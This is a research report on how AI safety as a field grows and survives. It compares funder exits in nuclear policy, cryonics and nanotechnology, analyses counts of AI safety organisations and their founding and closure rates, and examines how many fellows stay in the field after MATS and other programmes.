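In nuclear policy, think tanks, university groups and campaigners try to prevent nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons. The MacArthur Foundation began funding this work in the 1980s. When it decided to close its wider peace and security programme, Inside Philanthropy's *Scary Stakes* reported that it would continue its nuclear work through a "big bet", one of its large, time-limited programmes.

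The MacArthur Foundation gave the nuclear field roughly $100 million from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year. It estimated that this was around 45% of all philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. Under an ambitious new strategy, the foundation hoped for a more stable system of international nuclear controls by 2025, and for countries to be committed to a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

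MacArthur hired the consultancy ORS Impact in 2017 to evaluate its nuclear strategy. The evaluation (ORS Impact, 2021) was based partly on an analysis of how Congress talked about nuclear issues and a scorecard of legislation. The evaluators could not see a clear path from the work on weapons-usable material to the strategy's longer-term goals. They did not set out to judge the wider field or MacArthur's grantees in general. The United States' withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 had also worked against the strategy.

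MacArthur nevertheless decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field altogether. Valerie Chang, who led the nuclear team, said in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that the decision followed a midpoint review of the programme. The foundation also had a fairly new president, so the review may not have been the only reason. Groups that did not work on weapons-usable material lost their funder too.

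The MacArthur Foundation gave its nuclear grantees more warning than many donors do, announcing its exit in early 2021 and planning to finish funding in 2023. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* counts 52 final grants and investments, worth about $30 million, meant to bring in new people, support new ideas and preserve important existing work. In the last round, worth just over $6 million, nine organisations received money to empower new voices and underrepresented communities, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees*. That was a worthwhile aim, but a field can't keep many more newcomers if the organisations that would employ them are losing their largest donor.

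Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that the field would be about $5 million a year short after 2023, even with new donors. If she was comparing this with MacArthur's usual $17 million, she expected others to replace about two-thirds of the money. She also argued that replacing all of it would not be enough, because the field was already neglected.

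By February 2024, as MacArthur wound down several programmes, grantees were reporting serious problems. They told Inside Philanthropy, for its article *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that the nuclear field faced the most acute challenges. This could be true even if Toma's estimate was right, because a think tank that loses a $500,000 grant is no better off if a new donor gives the same amount to another organisation.

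The MacArthur Foundation's evaluation of its final grants, which covers 2021 to 2024, is somewhat more encouraging. It found that many of the organisations the rest of the field relies on had made progress in dealing with financial instability. But the evaluators also thought MacArthur had left at a sensitive moment, with global risks rising and opinions on nuclear issues becoming more polarised. It is too early to know how many of these organisations will last, and their progress could be anything from finding a new long-term donor to running a slightly smaller deficit.

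Governments also need nuclear experts in weapons laboratories, foreign ministries and inspection agencies, and the US Department of Energy pays universities to train some of them. But an analyst who publicly criticises a government's plans for new missiles can't usually do the same job inside that government. People may therefore stay in nuclear work while independent criticism declines.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

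These three fields were all fairly well established by the time their funders left, but some fields never get that far. While working for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2017) studied how young fields grow, especially those that donors had tried to enlarge, in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. He first concluded that donors had already tried most of the obvious methods and that these often worked. Open Philanthropy's *New report on early field growth* lists some of them, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres. He included cryonics and molecular nanotechnology as examples of failure, though he studied them less closely than some of his other cases.

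Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures, would have been its natural allies, but many regarded it as fraud. By one cryonicist's account, they denied colleagues involved in cryonics promotion within their professional societies and changed the rules to keep out new members who were involved in it. They also reportedly threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. This account may be biased, but if it is even roughly right, young scientists had good reason to stay away from cryonics.

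Two American cryonics organisations founded in the 1970s are still open. They are supported largely by their members and don't depend on a foundation. But cryonics still has very few researchers and almost no established way of training more, so income from the public doesn't guarantee that a field will renew its people.

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about molecular nanotechnology, which he imagined as machines that could build things atom by atom. His technical book, *Nanosystems*, followed in 1992. By then "nanotechnology" was becoming a fashionable word, and in 2000 the US government announced a national initiative that was soon spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Most of the money went to chemistry, materials and electronics rather than Drexler's machines. Some leading scientists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley,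 argued that those machines could not work.

The number of professors and grants in nanotechnology grew greatly, but very little of that growth was in the research Drexler had proposed. The same could happen to AI safety if most new spending on "safety" went to making commercial products more reliable.

A field's failure to grow is a loss only if the work was worth doing. If cryonics or Drexler's machines can't work, scientists were right to spend their time on something else.

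### Who pays once the donor has gone

The table compares how people in each field could earn a living and train newcomers without the original donors. The nuclear policy entries are the least certain because MacArthur left so recently.

| Field | Other sources of jobs | Other sources of training | Work with the weakest independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative care | Hospitals, with income from Medicare and other insurers | Accredited fellowships | Some fellowship places |
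| Conflict resolution | Fees, courts and universities | Degrees and private courses | Public disputes and research centres |
| Nuclear policy | Governments and universities | University programmes, some with public money | Independent analysis and campaigning |
| Cryonics | Members' fees | Almost none | Research |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Universities, mostly for other kinds of nanotechnology | University science degrees | Drexler's original programme |

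Palliative care probably did best because hospitals wanted the service, insurers paid for some of it, and doctors had a recognised way to qualify. Mediators had customers and university courses, but no similar link between training and jobs. Many of the possible employers for nuclear analysts did not want independent criticism.

Creating a licensed specialty isn't enough to sustain a field. Geriatrics, the medical care of older people, is another of Muehlhauser's cases. The John A. Hartford Foundation was a committed donor, and American doctors have been able to certify in the specialty since 1988. Yet the number of certified geriatricians has fallen since 2000, and many fellowship places go unfilled each year. Low pay is one likely reason, since geriatricians can earn less than colleagues who skipped the extra year of training. A funder who wants to create a profession should therefore check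 whether people would choose the job after qualifying.

How a donor leaves a field seems to matter less than who else will pay for the work. MacArthur's final $30 million for nuclear groups was fifteen times the Project on Death in America's main exit grants, yet those groups seem to have had a harder time than the Project's grantees. The comparison is rough because MacArthur supplied a much larger share of its field's philanthropic money. Endowments don't reliably solve the problem either, as the Ford Foundation's grants to orchestras showed.

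AI safety looks most like nuclear policy. A technical researcher whose nonprofit closed would have a reasonable chance of finding another job at a frontier lab, a government institute or a university. But a lab has less reason to hire someone who publicly criticises labs or campaigns for stricter rules. That work depends more on philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving supplies a larger share of AI safety's philanthropic money than MacArthur did in the nuclear field. If Coefficient Giving left, the number of people working on AI safety might fall only a little, but the field might lose much of its independent criticism.

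Laws could provide another source of income. If governments required developers to get independent audits of their most capable models, outside evaluators would have paying customers, just as court rules brought work to mediators. The auditors' independence would then depend on who chose and paid them. A lab that could pick its own auditor might avoid the strictest auditors.

### Why the successes may mislead

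The five histories are a small, non-random sample, and all are mainly about the United States. Muehlhauser found possible cases in earlier research on the history of philanthropy and a published collection of case studies, among other sources. A foundation that spent $5 million on a field that disappeared within three years is unlikely to appear in such a collection. If the forgotten fields also had fellowships, conferences and research centres, finding these in the successful fields tells us little about why those fields lasted.

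Funders also paid for much of the evidence. The Open Society Institute reviewed its own project, Hewlett published Kovick's review, and MacArthur hired its evaluators and had its staff help check their work for accuracy. Readers have reason to be wary of the praise, but less reason to doubt the criticism, since a foundation has little to gain from admitting that it left a fragile field behind or from publishing doubts about its own strategy.

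The reviews also came too soon. Kovick wrote within about a year of Hewlett's last grants, and the Open Society Institute's report appeared ten months after its project ended, before palliative medicine had become a recognised subspecialty. A reviewer in 2005 could reasonably have called both fields promising, but could not have known which would offer more secure careers. Bridgespan (2026) describes a more thorough evaluation of early mathematics teaching, which covered students' results as well as the state of the field, but it too took place while the funder was still involved. To test whether a field can outlast its donor, someone would have to list the people working in it when the last grant ended and find out, ten years later, how many were still there and whom they had trained.

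## How many AI safety organisations open and how many close

There is no official register of AI safety organisations, so estimates of how many open and close rely on lists compiled by individuals. The most detailed list, in Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), covers 70 technical research organisations and 45 that work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects.

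McAleese found organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that browses many sites and writes a report. He estimated each organisation's staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time workers count as one) from its website's team page, LinkedIn and published work. His count for September 2025 was about 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs. Curves fitted to the data since 2010 show the number of technical organisations growing by 24% a year and their FTEs by 21%. The non-technical figures fitted a straight line well.

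McAleese calculated the 21% growth rate for staff by assuming that every organisation had always been its present size. The estimates therefore include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. All the growth comes from new organisations, because the assumption leaves out hiring by existing ones. It also overstates the early field's size, so staff numbers probably grew faster than 21%.

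McAleese's earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), found about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Three years later, the technical total had doubled and the non-technical total had quintupled. The comparison is imperfect because McAleese found more organisations the second time, including some that had existed in 2022, and critics of the first count thought it had included some researchers twice.

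### Founding and closure rates

Each technical entry has a founding year and, if McAleese knew of one, a year of closure. The table turns these into annual rates.

| Year | Existing at start | Opened | Closed | Founding rate | Closure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16 | 9 | 0 | 56% | 0% |
| 2022 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| 2023 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 2024 | 50 | 15 | 3 | 30% | 6% |
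| 2025, to September | 62 | 5 | 0 | 8% | 0% |

Of the 70 entries, 45 date from 2022 or later. In 2024, the only year with any closures, the founding rate was 30% and the closure rate 6%, for net growth of 24%. McAleese's fitted rate is also 24%, but this is a coincidence, since his curve covers fifteen years and the annual rates vary a lot. The colonisation rate in Levins's model would be higher than the 30% founding rate because some places are already taken.

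Most of the new organisations are tiny. The 15 that opened in 2024 had a median of three FTEs, and 44 of their 83 FTEs worked at two interpretability groups, Goodfire and Transluce. Measured by staff, the founding rate for 2024 was about 15%, half the rate measured by number of organisations, and the closure rate was just under 5%.

Five organisations on the list opened in the first nine months of 2025. One reader wondered whether growth was levelling off, and McAleese replied that the year wasn't over. At the same pace, the full-year founding rate would still be only about 11%. But a group that started in June may not have had a website by September, so a list like this will nearly always undercount openings in its latest year.

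The spreadsheet also contains small errors. Apart Research, which runs research sprints for newcomers, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese reports 68 active technical organisations, but the count from the table is 67, or 66 without the duplicate. The staff column adds up to 649, not 645. These errors change the 2024 rates by no more than about a percentage point.

### Closures that nobody recorded

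The closure rate is much less reliable than the founding rate. McAleese listed organisations that could still be found in 2025, so he may have missed a group that closed in 2022 and let its website lapse. His list has 33 technical organisations that opened from 2021 to 2023, and only one of them had closed by September 2025. About half of new American businesses close within five years. At a similar rate, about a dozen of the 33 would have closed. University groups and government institutes probably last longer than businesses, but one closure still seems too few.

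A few omissions from the list would noticeably change the closure and growth rates for 2024. If the list missed five organisations that were open at the start of the year and closed during it, the closure rate would be 15% (8 of 55) and net growth would fall to 13%. If it missed twelve, closures would equal openings and the field wouldn't have grown. The list also misses many groups that stayed open, and adding 20 of those to the existing list would cut the closure rate to about 4%.

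Ought, a nonprofit that worked on AI alignment, is one of the organisations missing from McAleese's tables. In September 2023 it sold its intellectual property to a new company, Elicit, which is also missing, and most of its staff moved there to build a research tool for scientists. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) compares the change with OpenAI's move towards profit, though one of its readers pointed out that Ought later got about $8 million for its Elicit shares and can spend this on its original mission. Ought still exists but no longer employs a research team.

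The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, appears in both of McAleese's lists. The technical list shows it closing in 2024, and the non-technical list shows it opening that year as an advocacy group. MIRI actually stayed open and shifted from research to advocacy. Three of the 50 organisations (6%) closed in 2024 if MIRI's shift counts as the closure of a technical research group, and two (4%) if it doesn't. The 6% figure is more useful for studying renewal, because newcomers can't learn technical research from an advocacy campaign.

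The non-technical list has 32 organisations at the start of 2024 and 11 openings during the year, including MIRI. That is a founding rate of 34%, or 31% without MIRI. McAleese recorded no closure dates for this list, so its closure rate can't be calculated.

Later directories have the same weakness. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations*, from 2026, lists 117 organisations and marks all of them as active. To measure closures properly, someone would have to take an old list and check what happened to every organisation on it.

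### Who is missing from the count

Several researchers told McAleese that he had undercounted universities. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 on the list. Many academics also work on safety without belonging to anything called a safety organisation. McAleese had already guessed in an earlier forum discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that academic safety work had grown faster than the new nonprofits.

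Chinese groups are also underrepresented in the technical list, which has only one, at Peking University. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, counted 57 frontier safety papers from China in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups are at universities.

Some entries are too high. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on the relevant risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association has 10 FTEs in McAleese's table, but according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* it is a network of existing institutions with no staff of its own.

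Those notes come from an attempt in spring 2026 to map the whole field, including each organisation's headcount and spending, for the training programme MATS, which planned to publish the results in a formal report. The contractor kept finding the same people in senior roles at several organisations, often because they had funded those organisations. The contractor also found many websites that someone seemed to have built in a weekend and then abandoned. A count of websites would therefore include organisations that never really opened and miss some closures.

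The biggest omission may be Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded in June 2024. The contractor estimated its staff at 50, which would tie it with the UK's AI Security Institute at the top of the technical list. But it is doubtful that it belongs there, because the company is trying to build superintelligence and its website had little more than a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants. It may do valuable safety research in secret, but outsiders can't learn much from it.

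Grassroots campaigns are also hard to count. McAleese included a few, such as Pause AI. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) lists more of them as of November, but most of the descriptions came from the groups and nobody had independently checked them.

### Where founders come from

Many founders come from existing organisations. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, as did Paul Christiano, who started the Alignment Research Center. That centre's evaluation team later became METR, an independent nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. In McAleese's table, these three organisations together have 75 safety FTEs, five times as many as OpenAI. Counting only OpenAI's present safety team would therefore miss most of its contribution, although many of those 75 people might have found safety work anyway.

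NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that two former Google employees raised $6.5 million in 2026 for Sampura Research, a nonprofit that aims to oversee models by combining human and AI judgement. Leaving a large company to start a laboratory has become common across AI. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count of 29 such laboratories in two years, with $23 billion between them. Only some of them have safety as a central aim, so most of this growth is probably in AI rather than in AI safety.

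Fellowships are a second source of new organisations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, grew out of the MATS fellowship, as did the smaller research groups Timaeus and Cadenza Labs. All three opened in 2023, and by 2025 they had 30 FTEs between them. MATS has grown from 15 participants to 175, according to *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a BlueDot Impact podcast interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd. Even if a small share of fellows start organisations, a programme of that size could produce several a year.

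Incubators, which give founders advice, contacts and sometimes money, are newer. They include Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and a programme run by Constellation. They publish a lot about what they offer but very little about their results. To judge them, a funder would need to know how many of their organisations were still operating after two or three years, and what happened to the applicants they turned down. As of late 2026, none of the main incubators seems to have published both. It is also unclear whether they have too few good applicants or more than they can support.

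These routes all favour people already in the field. Someone who can run an organisation but has never published research will struggle to get into a research fellowship, and may then lack the reputation that an incubator or donor looks for.

### The argument over founding more

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently co-founded Apollo Research, argued that the field needed many more organisations and that existing ones were turning away far too many good people. He estimated that for every place there were two people who could contribute within a month, and twenty who could do so within six months with decent mentorship. He admitted that these numbers were intuitions, based partly on applications to his own organisation.

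He also thought little would be lost if a new organisation closed after a year, because its staff would have learned something and could apply elsewhere, and many of them wouldn't have been working on safety without it. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year's trial.

Finally, Hobbhahn argued that AI safety should grow tenfold every two years. The field had a few hundred people when he wrote, whereas the Manhattan Project had employed about 130,000 and the Apollo programme about 400,000. At McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year, tenfold growth would take about twelve years.

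The usual objection to founding more organisations is that the field is short of mentors and research ideas, and that new organisations don't supply either. Hobbhahn answered that people learn to lead by trying, and that many experienced researchers were at large labs where they supervised few newcomers. He is probably right that some junior researchers would make good managers. But the record for 2024 suggests that founding organisations is, by itself, a slow way to create jobs, since thirteen of that year's fifteen new technical organisations had places for only 39 people between them.

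Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field gives researchers and well-known writers more status than people who build organisations, which pushes potential founders away. He acknowledged that he had less evidence than he would like and, as a founder himself, a conflict of interest. He also responded to the worry that growth would lower the quality of research, arguing that most smart people don't yet work on AI safety, so average quality need not fall, and that a larger field could achieve more even if it did.

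One critic pointed out that the obvious examples of AI safety founders are the people who started OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone who thinks those companies have made AI more dangerous will see the many organisations descended from OpenAI as a warning. Another critic argued that safety founders should take fewer risks than ordinary entrepreneurs, because a safety organisation that fails badly can damage the cause it was meant to serve, while an investor in a failed start-up loses only the investment. Kidd replied that a new group would find it fairly hard to do significant harm, because so much effort across the economy already goes into making AI more capable, though he allowed for exceptions such as a new frontier lab or a toxic advocacy group. His argument seems right for research teams of three people or fewer, as most of the 2024 newcomers were.

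Good founders may be scarcer in some years than in others. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) writes that when he advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants, he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, had plenty in 2024 and saw even more in 2025, many of them outgrowing what the fund could support. His standards may have changed, and the fund also supports work outside AI. Still, his experience suggests that money was a tighter limit than founders in 2025, before the large increase in grants in 2026.

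Some founders hope to avoid that limit by selling something. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares AI safety to cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry whose customers pay because they can't do business safely without it. McAleese's list already includes several companies that sell AI security. They would still have income if they lost a donor, but they will tend to work on the risks that customers notice.

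### How varied the organisations and their research are

The five largest technical entries have about 31% of the active FTEs, whichever of the two Apart entries one removes, and the five largest non-technical entries have about a third. This isn't extreme concentration. The largest entries on the two lists, the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, are publicly funded, so neither depends on the philanthropists who fund most of the nonprofits. The true share of the biggest organisations is probably higher, though. McAleese gives Anthropic 40 safety FTEs and OpenAI 15, and some readers were surprised that his figures for the labs were so low.

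Research topics are more concentrated. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based only on their titles and abstracts, and found 2,182 safety papers. Interpretability (35%), red-teaming (19%) and alignment training (18%), which tries to make models behave as intended, together made up 72% of these. The study had 19 safety topics, but the papers were about as concentrated as if they had been spread evenly over five.

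The study mainly aimed to show that safety research neglects racism, and it found that none of the 2,182 papers named Black communities in their abstracts. It also found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while about 1% studied people and fewer than 1% drew on systems in use. This is a weakness in the field's response diversity, because if automated tests poorly predicted how models behave in the world, nearly all of these papers would be affected at once, whatever their topic.

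Conference papers, however, give a distorted view of what safety organisations do. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers in total on controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk, which are four of the field's best-known concerns. Yet the three organisations that McAleese classes under evaluations (METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute) together have 100 FTEs, about a sixth of the technical total. Much of their work appears in reports and online papers instead. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 papers on testing capabilities, 13 on testing autonomy and 6 on weapons of mass destruction. The review uses different categories, and its compilers say in their introductory post that they spent only about two hours on each entry, but it clearly includes work missing from the conferences.

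The definition also matters. Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow one and put general work on reliability in a separate class. A person checked 131 labels on which two language models had disagreed and found that the study's label was right 73% of the time. These were the hardest cases, so the overall error rate should be lower, and errors on that scale would be unlikely to erase the top three topics' lead.

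### Consultants as a possible reserve

If the field lost many of its researchers, it might be able to hire replacements from outside. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) identified 403 IT consultancies offering machine-learning services, with about 3.3 million employees in total, and used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many of those employees could do technical research. The central estimate was 1,121 (80% confidence interval 252 to 3,165), nearly twice McAleese's count of technical safety FTEs.

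Even that wide interval may be too narrow, because such people are so rare. When Schons and colleagues tested their method on profiles that humans had already rated, it wrongly accepted about 7% of unsuitable people. Applied directly to 3.3 million employees, that error rate would produce about 240,000 false matches. They corrected for such errors with a statistical model, so their estimate depends heavily on that correction. They also checked the method on companies with well-known research staff. It gave high counts for OpenAI but found nine researchers among 2,000 employees at Anthropic, for which they lacked full profiles.

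Schons and colleagues got more encouraging results from a practical test. They approached 97 companies and invited eight to spend three days on a real research task, making a model forget dangerous knowledge in stages. Three did very well, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed. But more than half of the 97 were not among the 403 consultancies, and the eight had applied and passed a first selection, so their success rate can't be generalised to the whole pool. AI agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both 2025 models, all failed the same task. Current models might well do better, which would make hired engineers less valuable as a reserve.

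The consulting firms charged $45 to $350 an hour, except for two that did the trial for free, and the larger firms tended to want big contracts. Even the best teams preferred to have someone from outside, such as a senior alignment researcher, choose the problem and decide what counted as success. Consultants could therefore replace some of the people who run experiments, but each team would need time from the senior researchers who also supervise newcomers to the field.

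## Who stays in the field after a training programme

Many of AI safety's potential senior researchers now enter the field through a fellowship. About twenty research fellowships will together train an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. How much the field gains depends on how many of them stay, and how many of those go on to train others.

### Getting in

Most fellowships reject nearly all applicants, often more than 95%. MATS accepted 33% in summer 2022, its first open round, and 4.3% in summer 2025. These rates understate an applicant's chance of getting into at least one programme, because many people apply to several. Someone who applied to five, each with a 4% acceptance rate, would have an 18% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. But the same strengths impress most selectors, so a few people get several offers and many get none.

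MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. A language model first screened out the 10% who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest. In the largest track, empirical research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. The 804 people who got through this stage applied to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Each cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

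Applications are a poor predictor of who will do well. MATS (2026) compared applications with mentors' later ratings and concluded that the applications explained at most about 25% of the variation in ratings, although the figure for one of the three cohorts was 34%. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. The test may still be useful, since most people who did badly on it never had a mentor to rate them. But the result suggests that some rejected applicants would have done as well as those who got in.

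MATS gave its summer 2026 fellows twelve weeks of mentoring, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and expected about three-quarters of them to continue in a funded extension of six to twelve months. That autumn it began running three fellowships a year instead of two, and added a track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building.

Frontier labs have started their own programmes. More than 200 people have been through the Anthropic Fellows programme since early 2025. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a similar scheme running from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI's staff mentor the fellows, who get a stipend and computing support but no access to the company's internal systems. The labs pay for these programmes, so the programmes would survive the loss of a philanthropic donor, but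 a slump in the AI industry could end them. Anthropic says over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, but it does not say how many still work on safety.

### What MATS knows about its alumni

The most detailed figures on what fellows do next come from MATS. In 2024 it surveyed all participants in its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%.

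The response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni, so about 85 didn't reply. The 78% represents 56 people. Retention among all alumni would be 36% if none of the 85 had stayed in the field, 63% if half had, and 90% if all had. Neither extreme is likely. Someone who has left the field has less reason to answer a survey about it, but a busy researcher at a lab may ignore it too.

The range changes if independent researchers don't count. About 35 of the 72 had a job or internship in alignment or control, which gives a minimum of 22% and a maximum of 76%. On the other hand, the survey's two alignment categories may not cover policy. One respondent wanted to continue working on AI policy in the US government, and it would be odd to count that person as having left the field.

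Later figures from MATS are higher and less detailed. When it invited applications for its ninth programme, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field. In its next call for applications, MATS said "about 80%" of alumni and dropped the 2025 cut-off. Both calls were advertisements for the programme, and MATS did not explain in either how it had calculated the figures.

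The 80% figure could still be right. For the 2024 group to reach it, about 82% of the people who didn't reply must have stayed in the field, slightly more than the share among those who replied. That would be surprising, but the later figure also covers newer cohorts, who may have found work more easily, and MATS may have tracked people through public profiles instead of relying on replies.

Even if the 80% figure is right, it combines alumni who had finished less than a year earlier with others who had finished more than three years earlier. Recent newcomers to astronomy, ecology and robotics stop publishing at a rate that would leave about 76% still publishing after two years. Publishing is a stricter test than having a job in the field, so MATS's figure is respectable but not exceptional by comparison.

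### Five months after an extension

Thirty-six people took part in a four-month extension of the MATS programme that ended in July 2024. About five months later, MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 of them. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety and four (22%) were doing some related work. The retention rate among these 18 was therefore 61%, or 83% if the four doing some related work are included.

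Of the 18 people, six were independent researchers, four were doing PhDs, one had co-founded an organisation, one was building skills in industry and three had no job. MATS gives two figures for those who had joined organisations: 6% at technical safety organisations and about 17% at established organisations. The higher figure amounts to three people, which brings the total to 18. But MATS also mentions someone who took a non-safety technical job at a frontier lab, so the three may not all have been working in AI safety.

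Almost all respondents to a survey at the end of the extension had wanted a job at an existing organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier lab and succeeded. Many worried that labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience, and people from outside the United States worried about visas. MATS considered the unemployment a partial failure of its career support, but noted that there were fewer jobs than people who wanted them.

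These numbers are small and cover only half of one cohort, but they are useful because they describe people in the months when they were most likely to leave. A survey taken five months after the main programme would find most fellows still funded by MATS, because the extension can now last a year.

### A survey that contradicts itself

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies and analysed 106 of them. Depending on the cohort, 83% to 100% of respondents apparently worked at a safety organisation, and 50% to 100% at a frontier lab. In the most recent cohort, all 18 people were at a frontier lab and 17 were also at a safety organisation.

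Some people could reasonably tick both boxes, but it is hard to believe that nobody in the group worked outside a frontier lab. MATS's written conclusions give the share at safety organisations as 50–80% or more, which doesn't fit its own table well. The conclusions also rank new skills below contacts and a stronger CV among the programme's benefits, while the table ranks skills first, with 32 mentions. Someone probably made a mistake when coding or summarising the answers.

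MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound. Many respondents had also only just finished the programme. The survey therefore can't confirm the 80% figure, even though most of the numbers in its table are higher.

### Other fellowships

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships, mostly using LinkedIn. He chose programmes he thought could lead directly to a job, including GovAI, which specialises in AI governance, and Talos, which trains people for European AI policy.

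Of the 647, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one afterwards, so about 13 had done both. The table shows the six largest programmes.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
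| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay thought it inefficient that 11.1% went on to another fellowship, since none of the nine is meant to be much more senior than the others. One reader disagreed, arguing that some people need three months of funding and mentoring to change careers and others need six. Both may be right, because a second fellowship in a new subject could be worth the money, while a third in the same subject may mean that nobody will hire the person. The true figure is probably higher than 11.1%, since current fellows had not yet had the chance to do another fellowship and people may leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

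Because some people do more than one fellowship, the number of fellows also overstates the field's intake. If 12.4% of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 have done an earlier fellowship, only about 1,750 to 2,190 are new. The number of newcomers could be lower still, because the 2026 estimate includes part-time and introductory programmes that feed into later ones, so someone who does two in the same year counts twice.

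Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted. When a reader asked for his definition, he said he had no formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He pointed out that MATS had reported a similar figure. This is weak confirmation, because about a third of his profiles were of MATS fellows, and people who leave a field may be less likely to keep its fellowships on their profiles.

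### What "still in the field" can hide

A person can count as retained without having a secure place in the field. In the 2024 MATS survey, more than a third of those still working on alignment did so independently. Some independent researchers have good funding and prefer to work alone. Others are between grants, and one respondent said living on short-term grants had become too stressful.

Extensions make early retention look better too. The Pivotal fellowship in London lasts nine weeks and offers strong projects up to six more months of funding. It accepted about 90% of applications for extensions in a recent cohort. A survey six months after the main programme would therefore count many people as retained only because the same programme was still paying them. To find out whether the field can absorb its trainees, someone would have to survey them again after the extensions had ended and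 record who was paying them.

A single follow-up can also make people seem to have left the field when they will later return. A fellow who goes back to an unrelated PhD may finish it and join a safety group four years later. One MATS respondent was a postdoc working on other topics but still thought about alignment in their spare time. Repeated follow-ups would show whether such people usually come back, but neither MATS nor Clay has published data on the same people over several years.

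### What would have happened without the fellowship

None of these figures has a comparison group, and fellowships choose people who already want to work on AI safety and have shown they can do research. If 70% of fellows would have found safety work anyway, a programme with 80% retention adds 10 careers for every 100 fellows.

MATS has asked alumni what difference it made. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to interpret because "possibly" can cover even a very small chance. Answers about new organisations were more specific. Someone from Apollo Research said the organisation would not exist without MATS, while someone from Timaeus thought a similar research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, though more than a year later.

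Rejected applicants might provide a better test of a programme's effect than participants' guesses about what they would have done without it, which can be badly wrong. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, its co-director, Kidd, wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient and that some already had experience in AI safety research. He also argued that the right comparison for MATS is with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there. That is fairer than comparing MATS with doing nothing, although some rejected applicants would not get a grant.

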